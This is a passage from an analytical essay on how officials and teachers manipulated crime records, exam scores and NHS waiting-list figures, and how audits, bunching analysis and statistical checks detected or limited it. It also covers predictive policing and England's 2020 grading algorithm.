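The phone calls are what stop the decline, because they arrive however many cars are on the street. If patrols discovered every crime themselves, as they do with many drug offences, a year of the same downgrading would leave North with less than one car. The effect would also outlast its cause. With phone calls, the cars return to an even split once the station records honestly again, but without them the lopsided split would persist. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2018) proved a related result in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*: reports from residents weaken the loop but don't remove it unless the program also corrects for where the police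 have been looking. (Neither calculation allows for the chance that thinner patrols lead to more crime in North, and so to more calls.)

There is little evidence that the misclassified assaults in Los Angeles set off such a loop. The department used PredPol mainly to forecast burglaries, car thefts and thefts from cars, so misclassified assaults mostly did not enter its forecasts. A separate programme called LASER identified areas with a lot of gun crime, where misclassified shootings could have mattered more, but neither the newspaper nor the inspector general traced an error from a crime report to a patrol. A commander who wants more officers also has a reason not to downgrade crimes. Under a program like the one in the example, the district would lose patrols, just as the Washington commander had said would happen with a human chief. A commander would downgrade crimes only if the briefing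 mattered more to them than keeping those patrols.

The best-known study of bad data in such systems is *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions* (Richardson, Schultz and Crawford, 2019). It examined 13 American jurisdictions that had used or developed predictive policing and had also been under official scrutiny for corrupt, biased or otherwise unlawful policing. In nine of them, the police appeared to have had forecasting systems that could draw on data from the period of misconduct. The study counted deliberately manipulated crime statistics as dirty data, along with records of unlawful stops and arrests. It established an overlap in time and a serious risk, but without the vendors' training data it could not show how far dirty data had changed any forecast, or that a department had altered its records to influence one.

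Much of the software they wrote about is no longer in use. Los Angeles ended LASER in 2019 and PredPol in 2020, citing cost as the reason for ending PredPol. PredPol's maker renamed itself Geolitica and shut down at the end of 2023. Some of its staff and technology went to SoundThinking, the company behind the ShotSpotter gunshot detectors. SoundThinking had its own patrol-planning product, so the method continued after Geolitica closed. Since February 2025, the European Union has banned predictions that a person will offend if they are based solely on profiling or personality traits, but forecasts about places remain legal. The British government announced in August 2025 that it wanted an AI-assisted crime map of England and Wales in operation by 2030. The map's forecasts would depend partly on police records.

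### Repeated inspection in England and Wales

A decade earlier, in January 2014, the UK Statistics Authority had withdrawn its quality mark from those police crime records after a serving constable and other witnesses told a parliamentary committee about manipulated figures. The police inspectorate then audited all 43 forces. Its auditors started from the public's calls and other reports, decided which ones described a crime, and checked whether each crime had been recorded. Washington's police turned down a similar comparison in 2026, but their objection doesn't apply to this method because the auditors judged the content of the call instead of relying on the operator's category.

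In *Crime-recording: making the victim count* (2014), the inspectorate estimated that forces had failed to record 19 per cent of the crimes reported to them, more than 800,000 a year. The share was 26 per cent for sexual offences and 33 per cent for violence. Inspectors also checked 3,246 cancelled crime records and found that forces had wrongly cancelled 664 of them, including more than 200 for rape. Heavy workloads and poor knowledge of the rules explained part of this. But in the inspectorate's survey of police officers and staff, 39 per cent of those who made recording decisions said performance and other pressures were distorting those decisions.

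From 2016 the inspectors revisited each force, published its grade and inspected the weak ones again. According to a 2024 review by the Office for Statistics Regulation, the Statistics Authority's regulatory arm, forces were recording 92.4 per cent of reported crimes in the latest inspections, up from 80.5 per cent in 2014. This large improvement coincided with the repeated audits, but every force was inspected, so there is no comparison group, and the scandal itself had made chief constables pay attention to recording. The improvement also made the figures harder to use. Recorded violence rose steeply after 2014, partly because the police were recording more of the offences reported to them, while the national crime survey showed no comparable rise.

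Greater Manchester Police is the best example of why inspections should be repeated. Inspectors found that its crime recording had improved by 2018, but when they returned in 2020, they found that it had recorded only 77.7 per cent of the crimes reported over the previous year. It had missed about 80,000 crimes, including more than a quarter of violent crimes. The chief constable stepped down that December, and the inspectorate kept the force under special monitoring until October 2022.

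## School test scores in New York, Washington and England

In the 2000s, New York State teachers marked the Regents examinations, the state's high school exit exams, for pupils at their own school, though not necessarily for pupils they taught. The exams are scored from 0 to 100. A pupil needed at least 55 in each of five core subjects for the lowest diploma, which the state was phasing out, and at least 65 in each for the Regents diploma. Unlike police commanders in Washington, who knew only that their chief wanted lower totals, the teachers knew the exact score a pupil needed and could often get the pupil there by giving an essay one more point.

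### Missing scores below the pass mark

Dee, Dobbie and colleagues (2019), in *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, analysed 1.6 million core exams that New York City pupils took between the autumn of 2003 and the summer of 2010. Too few scores fell just below 55 and 65, and too many fell at or just above them. The scores should have formed a smooth curve, because pupils could hardly aim for exactly 65 when only the markers had the chart that converted raw points into a final score.

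To estimate how many scores the markers had raised, the researchers fitted a curve to the number of exams at each score, leaving out the scores close to the two pass marks. They then extended the curve across the gaps to see what honest marking would have produced. If F̂ₛ is the share of exams that the curve predicts at score *s*, and Fₛ is the actual share, the share of exams raised over a pass mark is

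½ [ Σ(F̂ₛ − Fₛ) just below the mark + Σ(Fₛ − F̂ₛ) at or just above it ]

This is the average of the shortage on one side and the surplus on the other. Suppose the curve predicts 500 exams with scores from 60 to 64. If the records contain only 280, and there are 220 more than predicted at 65, markers have raised 44 per cent of the near misses.

Researchers who study bunching often have to infer from the data how far from the threshold people will go to cross it. In New York, they could use the marking rules to set the range of scores that manipulation would affect. Schools had to mark maths and science exams a second time if they scored from 60 to 64, so the range began at 60. It ended in the upper sixties because one extra essay point in English usually added four points to the final score, which turned a 63 into a 67. Using this range, Dee and colleagues estimated that markers had raised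 the scores on about 6 per cent of all core exams, and on 44 per cent of those that would otherwise have fallen just short.

Honest correction during the compulsory second marking probably does not explain the surplus. Teachers who look again at a near miss may find real mistakes, but honest re-marking would also lower some scores and raise others above the pass mark. In maths and science, almost the whole surplus was at exactly 55 and 65. The city's tests for younger pupils also had important cut-offs, but the state marked those tests centrally, and their scores show no jump.

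It is harder to say whether any particular score was false. Marking an essay takes judgement, and another marker might defend the extra point, much as a police officer might defend coding a shed break-in as theft. One chemistry exam in June 2001 had only multiple-choice questions, which leave no room for judgement in marking, and the jumps at its pass marks were clearly smaller than on similar exams. Some jumps remained, so some staff had apparently even changed or filled in answers.

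### Why teachers raised the scores

Manipulation of Regents scores was common in New York before schools faced the government penalties for poor results that many people blame for such cheating, which suggests that the penalties did not cause it. Dee and colleagues found that markers raised 60 per cent of near misses in 2001 and 2002. The federal No Child Left Behind Act began to affect New York's high schools in the 2002–03 school year, and the city later started giving schools grades from A to F that depended heavily on Regents pass rates. From 2008 to 2010, markers raised 42 per cent of near misses.

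The drop probably happened partly because the pass mark of 55 was losing its importance over those years, so it does not show that accountability made teachers more honest. Comparisons between schools in the same period are more informative, and they show almost no difference. Schools that had missed their federal targets raised 44.1 per cent of near misses, compared with 43.8 per cent at schools that had met them. Schools with a D or an F from the city raised 43.4 per cent, and those with an A or a B raised 42.1 per cent. In a randomised experiment, some schools could earn up to $3,000 per union-represented staff member, partly for better Regents results. They raised slightly fewer near misses than schools not offered the bonus.

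Dee and colleagues think teachers mainly wanted to spare pupils the consequences of narrowly failing. The practice seems to have depended on who was marking. A school that raised many scores in one history exam usually did so in the other, which the same teachers probably marked. The link between other pairs of subjects was mostly weak. A department's earlier rate of raising scores predicted its later rate when the staff stayed, but hardly did so when all the teachers had changed. Markers also raised 37 per cent of near misses in optional exams such as physics, so they weren't only helping pupils who might not graduate. Pupils with many absences or a record of bad behaviour got less help.

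The researchers reached this explanation largely by ruling out others, since they had no data on individual markers. Stakes could still matter under this explanation, because failing an exam hurt the pupil both before and after 2002. The study contradicts the narrower claim that teachers cheated to protect their school's rating or to earn a bonus.

### What stopped it, and what happened to the pupils

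In February 2011 the *Wall Street Journal* published an analysis of the odd scores. *The New York Times* then reported a state education official's statement that people had known of the anomalies for some time. That May the state barred schools from re-marking exams that had narrowly failed. In June 2012, 164 of the city's high schools sent their exams to central sites, where teachers from other schools marked them, and by June 2013 every high school in the city did so. The table shows the estimated share of near misses that markers raised over 65.

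| June exams | Schools that joined central marking in 2012 | Other schools |
|---|---|---|
| 2010, local marking with re-marking | 73% | 62% |
| 2011, local marking without re-marking | 17% | 13% |
| 2012 | 0.4%, indistinguishable from zero | 12% |
| 2013, central marking everywhere | None detected | None detected |

The ban on re-marking cost very little and removed about four-fifths of the manipulation. Central marking removed the rest, and here the evidence is stronger than for the inspections of English police forces, because in 2012 about half the schools still marked their own exams and could serve as a comparison. No school went straight from the old rules to central marking, so its effect without the ban is unknown. (Indonesia and parts of India have tried computer-based tests for the same purpose.)

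Dee and colleagues estimated how the raised scores affected pupils by comparing the change in outcomes after the reforms for pupils who scored close to 65 with the change for pupils who scored safely above it. A raised score increased a pupil's chance of graduating by about 17 percentage points. It also reduced the chance of taking the courses for the most advanced diploma by about 10 points, although this second estimate is imprecise.

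Of every 100 pupils who now failed because nobody raised their score, about 50 passed later and graduated with a normal diploma. Another 23 never passed but would not have graduated anyway. About 17 lost a diploma that a raised score would have given them. The remaining 10 passed later and took advanced courses they would otherwise have skipped, probably because they learned the basic material properly the second time. Across the city, manipulation had produced about 1,000 extra graduates a year.

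### Altered answer sheets in Chicago

Bunching reveals cheating only if teachers aim for a threshold. Teachers who want the highest possible class average can raise scores anywhere on the scale. In Chicago, elementary school pupils took a multiple-choice test every May, and staff "cleaned" the answer sheets before sending them off, erasing stray marks and darkening faint ones. In *Rotten Apples* (2003), Jacob and Levitt searched the answers of pupils in grades three to seven from 1993 to 2000 for signs that sheets had been altered.

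Their method combines two signs of cheating. If a teacher corrects the answers, the class makes a large gain that spring and a small one, or none, the year after, because the pupils haven't learned anything extra. Jacob and Levitt measured this as

SCORE = *g*₁² + (1 − *g*₂)²

where *g*₁ is the rank of the class's gain among comparable classes, from 0 to 1, and *g*₂ is the rank of the same pupils' gain in the following year. A class that ranks at 0.98 and then at 0.05 gets 1.86 out of a possible 2. If its pupils had kept what they learned and made an average gain the next year, the result would have been 1.21.

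The second sign is an improbable pattern of answers. Jacob and Levitt used each pupil's other test scores and background to estimate how likely that pupil was to choose each answer to each question. They then looked in each class for the run of consecutive answers shared by pupils that was least likely to have arisen by chance. It would be suspicious if fifteen weak pupils all got the last and hardest five questions right, but not if ten bright pupils all got the first five right. Three other measures covered how similar the answers were across the whole test, whether the similarity was concentrated in a few questions, and whether pupils had missed easy questions while getting hard ones right.

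Strange answers and score gains that later vanish can each occur without cheating. In most classes the two signs were almost unrelated, but among classes with the strangest answers, the share whose gains vanished rose steeply. Jacob and Levitt treated the excess over the normal trend as cheating. They estimated that between 3.4 and 5.6 per cent of classes a year cheated on at least one of four tests, depending on the cut-offs, and they summarise this as 4 to 5 per cent.

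They regard that as a minimum. When they simulated a teacher who corrected three answers for a quarter of the class, their method caught only 4 per cent of cases. When the teacher corrected six answers for half the class, it caught fewer than 60 per cent. They also left out the practice of filling in pupils' blank answers, which seems to have been common. The method wrongly flagged only 2 per cent of simulated classes that had made a large but genuine improvement.

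In 2002 the school district let Jacob and Levitt test the method on 117 classrooms, as they describe in *Catching Cheating Teachers* (2002). Specially trained staff from the district's central office gave a new version of the test a few weeks after the original and guarded the answer sheets, so the retest was a good independent benchmark. A typical pupil gains about 15 points a year. The most suspicious classes had gained 28.8 points in reading and lost 16.2 of them on the retest. Classes with large gains but ordinary answer patterns had gained 20.6 points and kept them all. The district opened investigations into 29 classrooms. Jacob and Levitt knew of only one case in the previous decade that had led to disciplinary action.

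Penalties for schools did affect suspected cheating in Chicago. From 1996 the district put schools on probation if fewer than 15 per cent of pupils reached the national norm in reading, and it soon began to hold back pupils in certain grades who scored too low. In classes one standard deviation below the average, one of these policies raised the rate of suspected cheating by 0.43 percentage points and the other by 0.65, from a base of 1.1 per cent per test. Stronger classes, which were at little risk from either policy, showed no significant change.

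The difference from New York may be due to what cheating involved. A Chicago teacher had to falsify an answer sheet or give pupils the answers, and few did so without a strong reason. A New York marker could help a pupil just by marking an essay or other open-ended answer a little more generously.

### Value-added ratings in Washington

Washington's public schools used test scores in a formula that helped decide which teachers to dismiss. Under the district's rating system, IMPACT, a "value-added" score made up half the rating of general teachers in grades four to eight, according to The Hechinger Report's *Accountable to whom*. The other half included classroom observation. When the system was new, the district dismissed 165 teachers, including 26 general teachers in those grades. It rated another 737 "minimally effective" and gave them a year to improve or lose their jobs. Officials heard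 appeals, but the calculation and its weight in the rating were fixed in advance.

A value-added score is meant to separate a teacher's contribution from what pupils already knew. A statistical model predicts each pupil's score from earlier scores and usually other characteristics. The teacher's value added is the average difference between the actual and predicted scores. Teaching weak pupils therefore does not put a teacher at a disadvantage, provided the earlier scores are accurate.

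In an invented example, the model predicts this year's score as 20 + 0.8 × last year's score. A teacher has 25 pupils who all deserved a 50 last year, so the model should predict a 60 for each. They learn a little more than usual and score 62, so the teacher's value added should be +2. But 13 of them came from a school where someone had altered their answer sheets to raise their scores to 65. The model now predicts a 72 for those 13, and each appears to fall 10 points short. The teacher's value added becomes (12 × 2 − 13 × 10) / 25, or about −4.2, which makes a slightly above-average teacher appear clearly below average.

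The same false scores would have raised the rating of the teacher who had those pupils the year before. In Chicago, Jacob and Levitt treated a large gain followed by a small one as evidence that the first teacher had cheated, whereas a value-added formula counts the small gain against the second teacher. The second teacher could avoid the low rating by inflating the scores again, but a third teacher would then face the same problem.

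Sarah Wysocki, who taught fifth grade in Washington, believed that something like this had happened to her. *When Value-Added Scores Don't Make Sense* (Loewus, 2012) summarises a *Washington Post* article about her case. Wysocki had excellent observation ratings and praise from parents and colleagues, but her value-added score was low and the district dismissed her. More than half of her pupils had come from a school under investigation for unusually many erasures on its tests. She said that some who had arrived with "advanced" scores could not read. The district rejected her appeal. Jason Kamras, who had created IMPACT, called such a gap between observations and value-added scores "quite rare" and said it did not necessarily mean anything had gone wrong.

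Many erasures are a reason to investigate a school, but pupils also correct their own answers, and the inquiry was still open when the article appeared. Wysocki's description of her pupils fits inflated scores, though she was contesting her dismissal when she gave it. Even proof of tampering would not show how far it had lowered her rating. That would require knowing what her pupils could do when they entered her class, and a supervised retest like Chicago's could have supplied that information only then. Whether or not tampering lowered her rating, the district's procedure is open to criticism because, as Loewus had already pointed out in July 2011, it was calculating teachers' ratings with scores from 100 schools still under investigation for cheating.

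A later mistake was easier to correct because the pupils' scores were sound and the calculation could be redone. Ujifusa (2014), in *D.C. Discloses Mistakes in ‘Value Added’ Scores*, reported that the contractor had miscalculated the scores of 44 of the 440 teachers whose ratings for 2012–13 depended significantly on them. Half of the 44 were rated too low and half too high. The district had dismissed one teacher as a result and said it was trying to reinstate that person. When pupils' scores are false, recalculating only repeats the wrong rating, just as researchers who reran Colombia's poverty formula on false answers got the same scores again.

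### England's grades in 2020

In England, teachers had to supply pupils' grades in 2020 after the government cancelled that summer's exams on 18 March because of the pandemic. The exam regulator, Ofqual, asked schools for the grade each pupil would most likely have achieved in each subject, and for a ranking of the pupils within each grade. Two members of staff had to approve the grades, and the head had to declare them correct. Ofqual told schools not to reveal the grades to pupils or parents, so that nobody could put pressure on teachers.

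Schools knew that a statistical model would adjust their grades based on their past results, but they still submitted much higher grades than usual. Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) reports that using the submitted grades would have raised the share of A* grades at A level, the main school-leaving qualification, from 7.7 per cent in 2019 to 13.9 per cent. The share of grades at B or above would have risen from 51.1 to 65 per cent.

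Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed said they had generally predicted how pupils would do on a good day. Suppose ten pupils each have an even chance of a B or a C. On a good day each gets a B, so the teacher submits ten Bs, although an exam would probably have produced about five. Each B is defensible on its own, but the total number of Bs is too high, even if no teacher meant to deceive anyone.

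Some schools may have raised their estimates because they expected the model to lower them, but high estimates alone don't prove this, since teachers tended to overestimate grades in ordinary years too. In earlier research, about a third of their estimates were too high, half were right and a sixth were too low. In 2011, teachers estimated that 77 per cent of some 332,000 pupils would get a grade C or above in GCSE English, an exam usually taken at 16, and 65 per cent did. Ofqual thought this gap was unusually wide because so much depended on a C, for schools as well as pupils.

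Ofqual trusted the rankings more than the submitted grades. Research suggested that teachers are better at judging which of two pupils is stronger than at predicting a grade. A ranking is also harder to inflate, because moving one pupil up moves another down. In most subjects at most schools, the model therefore did not use the submitted grades. It used the school's past results in the subject, adjusted for how well this year's pupils had done in earlier exams, to predict how many of each grade the school should get, then assigned those grades in rank order.

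Suppose a school enters 20 pupils for history, and the model predicts two A*s, four As, six Bs, six Cs and two Ds. The top two pupils in the ranking get the A*s, and the third gets an A, even if the teacher submitted an A* and had good evidence for it. The results would have been the same if the school had submitted cautious grades.

This worked at national level, where the share of A-level grades at A or above rose by only 2.4 percentage points. Ofqual reported that 96.4 per cent of the calculated grades were within one grade of the teacher's, but a pupil whose university offer required a B would not meet it with a C.

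The harm fell on particular groups of pupils. A very able pupil at a school with a weak record could miss a grade because nobody there had earned it before. In a statement to Parliament's Education Committee that September, Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor, said this affected about 0.2 per cent of grades. Ofqual could not tell in advance which of these grades deserved to change and had relied on appeals to correct them. It had also decided not to allow for a school's recent improvement, as it explained after its consultation.

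In subjects where a school had few pupils, there were too few past results to support a prediction, so the model gave more weight to the teachers' grades, and those pupils kept more of the grade inflation. Taylor acknowledged that this had favoured private schools and disadvantaged larger schools and colleges. He added that the private schools' relative advantage would have been greater without any adjustment, and that A and A* pupils in poorer areas had done relatively better under the model than under their teachers' grades. The Independent's *Ofqual ‘chose to carry on’ despite concerns over exam results algorithm* quotes Robert Halfon, who chaired the committee, as saying that Ofqual had recognised the problem with small schools and able pupils and gone ahead without a solution.

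The results stood for only a few days. On 17 August, after protests, the authorities decided to use the teachers' grades instead. Pupils kept the calculated grade if it was higher, as Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) confirms. Taylor told the committee that a better algorithm would not have made much difference, because pupils would not accept a lower grade without having had a chance to sit an exam.

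The reversal shifted the disadvantage to pupils whose teachers had graded strictly. *Why 'exams as usual' are a bad idea* (Sherwood, 2020) discusses one college whose submitted grades matched its average over the previous three years. This restraint had not helped the college under the model, which would have ignored generous grades too. Once the teachers' grades counted, its pupils had to compete for university places with pupils from schools that had submitted the grades their pupils might get on a good day.

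## Hospital waiting lists in England

In 2025 and 2026 the government paid English hospitals to remove entries that no longer belonged on their waiting lists, while also holding them to a target for how long the patients on those lists had waited. A hospital that removed an old entry could therefore earn money and move closer to the target, whether or not anyone had treated the patient. No inquiry has found that hospitals removed patients improperly to earn the money or meet the target, but nobody could detect such removals from the published statistics.

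### How the list works

The waiting list covers patients referred to a hospital consultant for non-emergency treatment. It counts each referral as a separate "pathway", so someone waiting for both a hip and a cataract operation appears twice. At the end of March 2026 it held 7.1 million pathways for about 6.0 million people, according to NHS England's *NHS referral to treatment (RTT) waiting times data March 2026* (2026).

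A clock starts with the referral and stops when treatment begins. It also stops without treatment if the patient declines it or dies, if a clinician decides not to treat, or if the patient or clinician chooses "active monitoring", which means watching the condition without treating it for now. If the consultant later decides to operate, a new clock starts at zero. Joining a transplant list also stops the clock, although the patient is still waiting for an organ.

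Under the NHS Constitution, at least 92 per cent of the pathways on the list should be no more than 18 weeks old. The NHS last met this standard about a decade ago. The government has promised to meet it again by 2029 and set an interim target of 65 per cent for March 2026.

The standard is a percentage of the list, so the effect of removing an entry depends on how long the patient has waited. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 pathways, 620 of them within 18 weeks, which is 62 per cent. If it removes 50 that are over 18 weeks, either by treating the patients or by deleting their entries, 620 out of 950 are within 18 weeks, or 65.3 per cent, and it meets the interim target. If it instead removes 50 that are within 18 weeks, its result falls to 60 per cent.

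Some waiting-list entries do need deleting, and checking whether an entry still belongs is called validation. Clerks look for duplicates and for patients who have died, moved abroad or paid for private treatment, and clinicians look for patients who have recovered or need a different service. (*Stop list GP cleansing until impact is independently reviewed, say doctors* (Pye, 2026) reports that a separate NHS England programme for family doctors' lists has removed nearly 830,000 possible "ghost patients" since November 2025.) Old waiting-list entries are the most likely to be out of date, so honest and dishonest clerks would both start with them.

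Validation can identify many patients who no longer need to be on a waiting list. NHS England's *NHS FDP supporting patients to be seen faster in London and Cumbria* describes a pilot in which hospitals used software to ask more than 5,400 patients whether they still needed their appointments. Eighty-two per cent replied, and the hospitals removed up to 14 per cent per campaign after those patients confirmed that they no longer needed to come. The 18 per cent who did not reply, nearly 1,000 people, are harder to classify, because some will have recovered and others will have changed their phone number.

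### Unreported removals

Each month, hospitals report how many clocks started, how many pathways they completed and how many remain on the list. These numbers do not add up, and NHS England calls the difference "unreported removals":

unreported removals = opening list + clock starts − completed pathways − closing list

Suppose a hospital begins the month with 1,000 pathways, starts 280 more and completes 240. It should end the month with 1,040. If it reports 1,000, there have been 40 unreported removals, one in seven of the 280 pathways that left the list.

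The sum doesn't show what happened to those 40. According to NHS England's *Derived unreported removals*, many such patients have been treated, but the hospital recorded it too late. Hospitals must submit each month's data by the thirteenth working day of the next month, and may count only pathways completed in the month they are reporting. If a clerk discovers in May that a patient had an operation in February, the patient comes off the list but is never counted among the completed pathways. Other unreported removals are duplicates, patients who missed their first appointment, or referrals to a hospital that doesn't do the operation. The same total would also include any patient the hospital wrongly removed who still needed treatment.

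Unreported removals are also a poor measure of validation. If a hospital validates an entry and records the end of the pathway before the monthly deadline, the removal counts as a completed pathway rather than an unreported removal. Ministers and their critics have both used "unreported removals" and "validation" interchangeably.

Hospitals can correct their figures for completed pathways every six months, which would let them add completions that were recorded late. Only two providers sent corrections for October 2025 to March 2026, according to NHS England's *May26 RTT statistical press notice* (2026).

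A software rule may also keep some patients out of the waiting-list figures. When no appointment is available, a referral made through the national booking system can go onto a holding list, and the system drops it after 180 days if nobody acts on it. Watson and Fisher (2025), in *Why is the planned care waiting list coming down*, point out that hospitals should include these referrals in their figures but do not always do so. Some dropped referrals may therefore be unreported removals, and others may never have been counted. In *Electronic referrals for ongoing care* (Dresti, 2026), England's health safety investigators discuss the danger to patients who "drop off" the booking system's worklists.

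### Thirty-three pounds per clock stop

For the financial year 2025–26, NHS England paid hospitals £33 for each clock stop above an agreed baseline. The payments came with three "validation sprints", which BBC Insight's *Trust given £460k for slashing waiting lists* dates to April 2025, July to September 2025 and January to March 2026. The government said the first sprint continued into June and estimated that it had produced about 250,000 more removals than in the same weeks a year earlier.

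The payments followed a formula, though a person still decided on each removal. The formula was hardly public. When an MP asked in February 2026 how the government calculated the payments, the reply left out the rate, which a minister gave in March in answer to a different question. The Conservative MP Stuart Andrew later sent the Office for Statistics Regulation a list of 26 such attempts by MPs to get information about removals, and the regulator published it as *Repeated parliamentary attempts to obtain information on NHS waiting-list validation and removals* (2026). By his count, four received an answer to the point asked.

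One of the answers put the total paid over the year at £32.535 million. At £33 each, that would cover about 986,000 clock stops, or 4.5 per cent of all the pathways that left the list. The health department says it does not hold a central count of the pathways that hospitals removed through validation. It could still pay for each clock stop because the formula used only the number of stops above the baseline, not the reason for each. The missing count matters because the list shrank by only 312,463 pathways over the year. If a third of the paid clock stops would not otherwise have happened that year, they would account for the whole fall.

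There is a reasonable case for paying hospitals to validate their lists, because validation takes staff time and a hospital that spends nothing on it will have a list full of errors. At Shrewsbury and Telford, which removed 14,148 patients, the chief operating officer said that problems left over from a change of computer system had inflated the list. But a hospital earned nothing when a check confirmed that a patient belonged on the list or found one left off by mistake. In January 2025, HSJ, a trade journal for health service managers, reported concerns that such payments could be "wide open to gaming". HSJ's *NHSE pays three trusts £1m each to remove patients from waiting lists* later reported that three trusts (the organisations that run NHS hospitals are called trusts) had received more than a million pounds each. A trust would need over 30,000 clock stops above its baseline to earn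 that much.

National guidance requires clinicians to agree before a hospital sends a patient back to the family doctor, and says that both the patient and the family doctor should get a letter. The government has published nothing on how often hospitals follow this guidance.

### The March 2026 target

The NHS met its target with 65.3 per cent, up from 62.6 per cent in February and 59.8 per cent a year earlier. The Nuffield Trust calculates in *Welcome news for Streeting as NHS target hit* (2026) that 70 per cent of the progress since April 2025 came in the last two months. According to an HSJ analysis summarised by Patient Safety Learning, 21 trusts made all of their improvement for the year in March.

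Unreported removals rose at the same time. They made up 17.1 per cent of all removals in March, the highest share since February 2024, according to Sky News' *Wes Streeting claims he hit his NHS targets*. NHS England reported 1.71 million completed pathways, so that share implies about 353,000 unreported removals. Hospitals started about 242,000 more pathways than they completed, so without the unreported removals the list would have grown by that number instead of shrinking by about 111,000.

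Experts quoted in HSJ's *Elective target hit after spike in ‘unreported removals’* attributed most of March's improvement to these removals. Whether that is right depends on what one compares them with. If every one of the 353,000 had waited more than 18 weeks, the result without them would have been 62.2 per cent, so they could explain the month's entire rise. But hospitals make unreported removals every month. At the usual share of about 14 per cent there would have been some 279,000, and adding the other 75,000 or so back to the list, again assuming that all were over 18 weeks, gives 64.6 per cent. By that comparison the extra removals explain at most 0.7 of the 2.7 points gained in March. That is a minor part of the improvement, though it could have been enough to carry the NHS over the line. (Validation that hospitals recorded as completed pathways would come on top, and nobody knows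 how much of it there was.)

Hospitals also treated more patients in those weeks. The government had added £120 million in short-term funding, and the Health Foundation's *Progress* (2026) notes that hospitals often run such sprints as extra evening and weekend clinics.

Nuffield Trust's *Waiting list progress stalls after NHS ‘sprint’* (2026) reported that the list grew again in April and progress on the 18-week measure stalled. The median wait rose from 11.3 weeks in March to 11.9 in June, according to NHS England's *Jun26 RTT statistical press notice* (2026). By September, the number of waits of more than a year had risen for four months in a row and was over 17 per cent above its March level, according to RCS England (2026), the surgeons' professional body.

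The setback is poor evidence of manipulation. The extra money and the last validation sprint ended together, and one would expect the loss of either to cause a halt in April. The rise in year-long waits is also unlikely to consist of wrongly removed patients coming back, because a patient who needs a new referral normally starts a new waiting-time clock and appears in the data as a recent arrival.

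### How much of the fall came from removals

Watson and Fisher, writing for the Nuffield Trust, a health research charity, concluded that the care reported by hospitals was not enough to explain the fall in the waiting list. In May 2025, hospitals completed 86 pathways for every 100 new referrals. At that rate the list should have grown, but it was shrinking. Over the previous two financial years, hospitals had made an average of 244,578 unreported removals a month. In several months, these removals outnumbered the pathways that would otherwise have been added to the list.

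This is arithmetically correct, but it would also have been correct in years when the list grew. Parallel Parliament's *NHS* (2026) reproduces a ministerial answer according to which 21.8 million pathways left the list in 2025–26, 18.6 million of them completed and 3.18 million as unreported removals. Without any unreported removals, the list would have grown by nearly 2.9 million that year, though nobody thinks all of those entries should have stayed on it.

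NHS England's main reply is that such removals are nothing new. They averaged 17 per cent of all removals before the pandemic and have averaged 14 per cent since 2021. Hospitals were therefore making them at a higher rate before anyone paid £33 for a clock stop, so the payment cannot be the main reason they exist. (NHS England's chief statistician has said that the share was around 15 per cent "for decades", but the data needed to calculate it begin in October 2015.)

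Sky News' *Nearly one fifth of improvement to hospital waiting list under Labour* calculated that the list had fallen by 330,000 under the Labour government but would have fallen by only 110,000 if unreported removals had stayed at their level under the Conservatives. The extra removals thus explain two-thirds of the fall. On the same data, they explain only about 17 per cent of the improvement if one also counts the growth that would have continued on the earlier trend, so each side can quote the percentage it prefers.

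The health department's own comparison is consistent with the lower figure. The department says in Healthcare Management's *Government denies massaging NHS waiting lists* that hospitals were completing 55,000 more pathways a month than before, while removals through validation were up by only 13,500. The department does not count validation removals, so the 13,500 is presumably the rise in unreported removals. The comparison leaves out referrals, which were rising nearly as fast as completed pathways.

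The more serious weakness in the official defence is that a completed pathway need not involve treatment. In June 2026 a minister told the Commons that over 85 per cent of removals resulted from patient care, which is roughly the share recorded as completed pathways. That category includes patients who declined treatment, died or went back to their family doctor. Parallel Parliament's *Hospitals* (2026) lists between 574,000 and 717,000 removals a month for reasons other than treatment from July 2024 to April 2025. Even if those totals include every unreported removal, most of the patients who left untreated must have been counted as completed pathways. In the year to March 2026, all the growth in completed pathways per working day came from those that ended without a hospital admission, which rose by 4.3 per cent, while those that ended in treatment with an admission fell by 0.8 per cent.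 Some of that growth was outpatient treatment, but the published figures don't separate it from the rest.

NHS England also argues that unreported removals resemble completed pathways. Hospitals recorded a reason for 113,000 of these removals in 2025. Treatment had started in 49 per cent of those cases, compared with 50 per cent of completed pathways. Decisions not to treat made up 23 per cent, compared with 29 per cent, and missed first appointments made up 11 per cent, compared with 1 per cent. This is somewhat reassuring, but those 113,000 were less than 4 per cent of a year's unreported removals, and hospitals that record a reason may well be the more careful ones. Nuffield Trust's *Consistent improvement needed after mixed progress during NHS ‘sprint’* calls the breakdown a step towards transparency, but one based on a snapshot of some patients.

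In a second check, which covers more cases, NHS England linked the removals to hospital activity and found some outpatient or inpatient care in at least 73 per cent of unreported removals, compared with at least 87 per cent of completed pathways. It considers both figures too low because the link misses scans and some other activity. That leaves up to about a quarter of unreported removals, perhaps 800,000 or more a year, with no recorded care. The check would also count a patient as having received care if they had seen a consultant but dropped off the list while still needing an operation.

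When the list fell by 87,000 in November 2025, press reports attributed the drop to validation, but Gooroo's *18-weeks recovery stalls as admissions fall*, an analyst's blog post on waiting times, found that unreported removals were not particularly high in that month or the next.

### The "Further Faster 20" trusts

The government's Further Faster 20 (FF20) programme sent teams of specialists to 20 trusts in areas with high economic inactivity. The government then announced that these trusts' waiting lists had fallen three times as fast as those elsewhere. The Health Foundation, another research charity, confirmed that the lists had fallen faster and investigated why. The table shows its results for the year to October 2025, as reported in Healthcare Management's *Think tank*.

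| | FF20 trusts | Other trusts |
|---|---|---|
| *Per 100 cases on the list in October 2024* | | |
| Cases added | 257.1 | 276.6 |
| Pathways completed | 223.1 | 236.2 |
| Other removals | 39.7 | 41.7 |
| Net change | −5.7 | −1.3 |
| *Change from the previous 12 months* | | |
| Referrals | +1.1% | +2.9% |
| Completed pathways | +0.3% | +3.7% |
| Unreported removals | +26.9% | −3.5% |

The specialist teams were supposed to make hospitals more productive, but completed pathways hardly increased. The Health Foundation attributes the difference between the two groups mainly to FF20 trusts receiving fewer referrals. Fewer referrals could mean that family doctors were treating more patients themselves, or that patients were finding it harder to see a consultant.

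Unreported removals matter more when the FF20 trusts are compared with their own past. The rate rose by 26.9 per cent in a year, from about 31 to 39.7 for every 100 cases. Had it stayed at 31, the FF20 lists would have grown by nearly 3 per cent instead of shrinking by 5.7 per cent. Even after the increase, these trusts made slightly fewer such removals for the size of their lists than other trusts did. It looks more as if the trusts were correcting their lists late than removing patients on an unusual scale, though only their records could settle it.

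### What the regulator found

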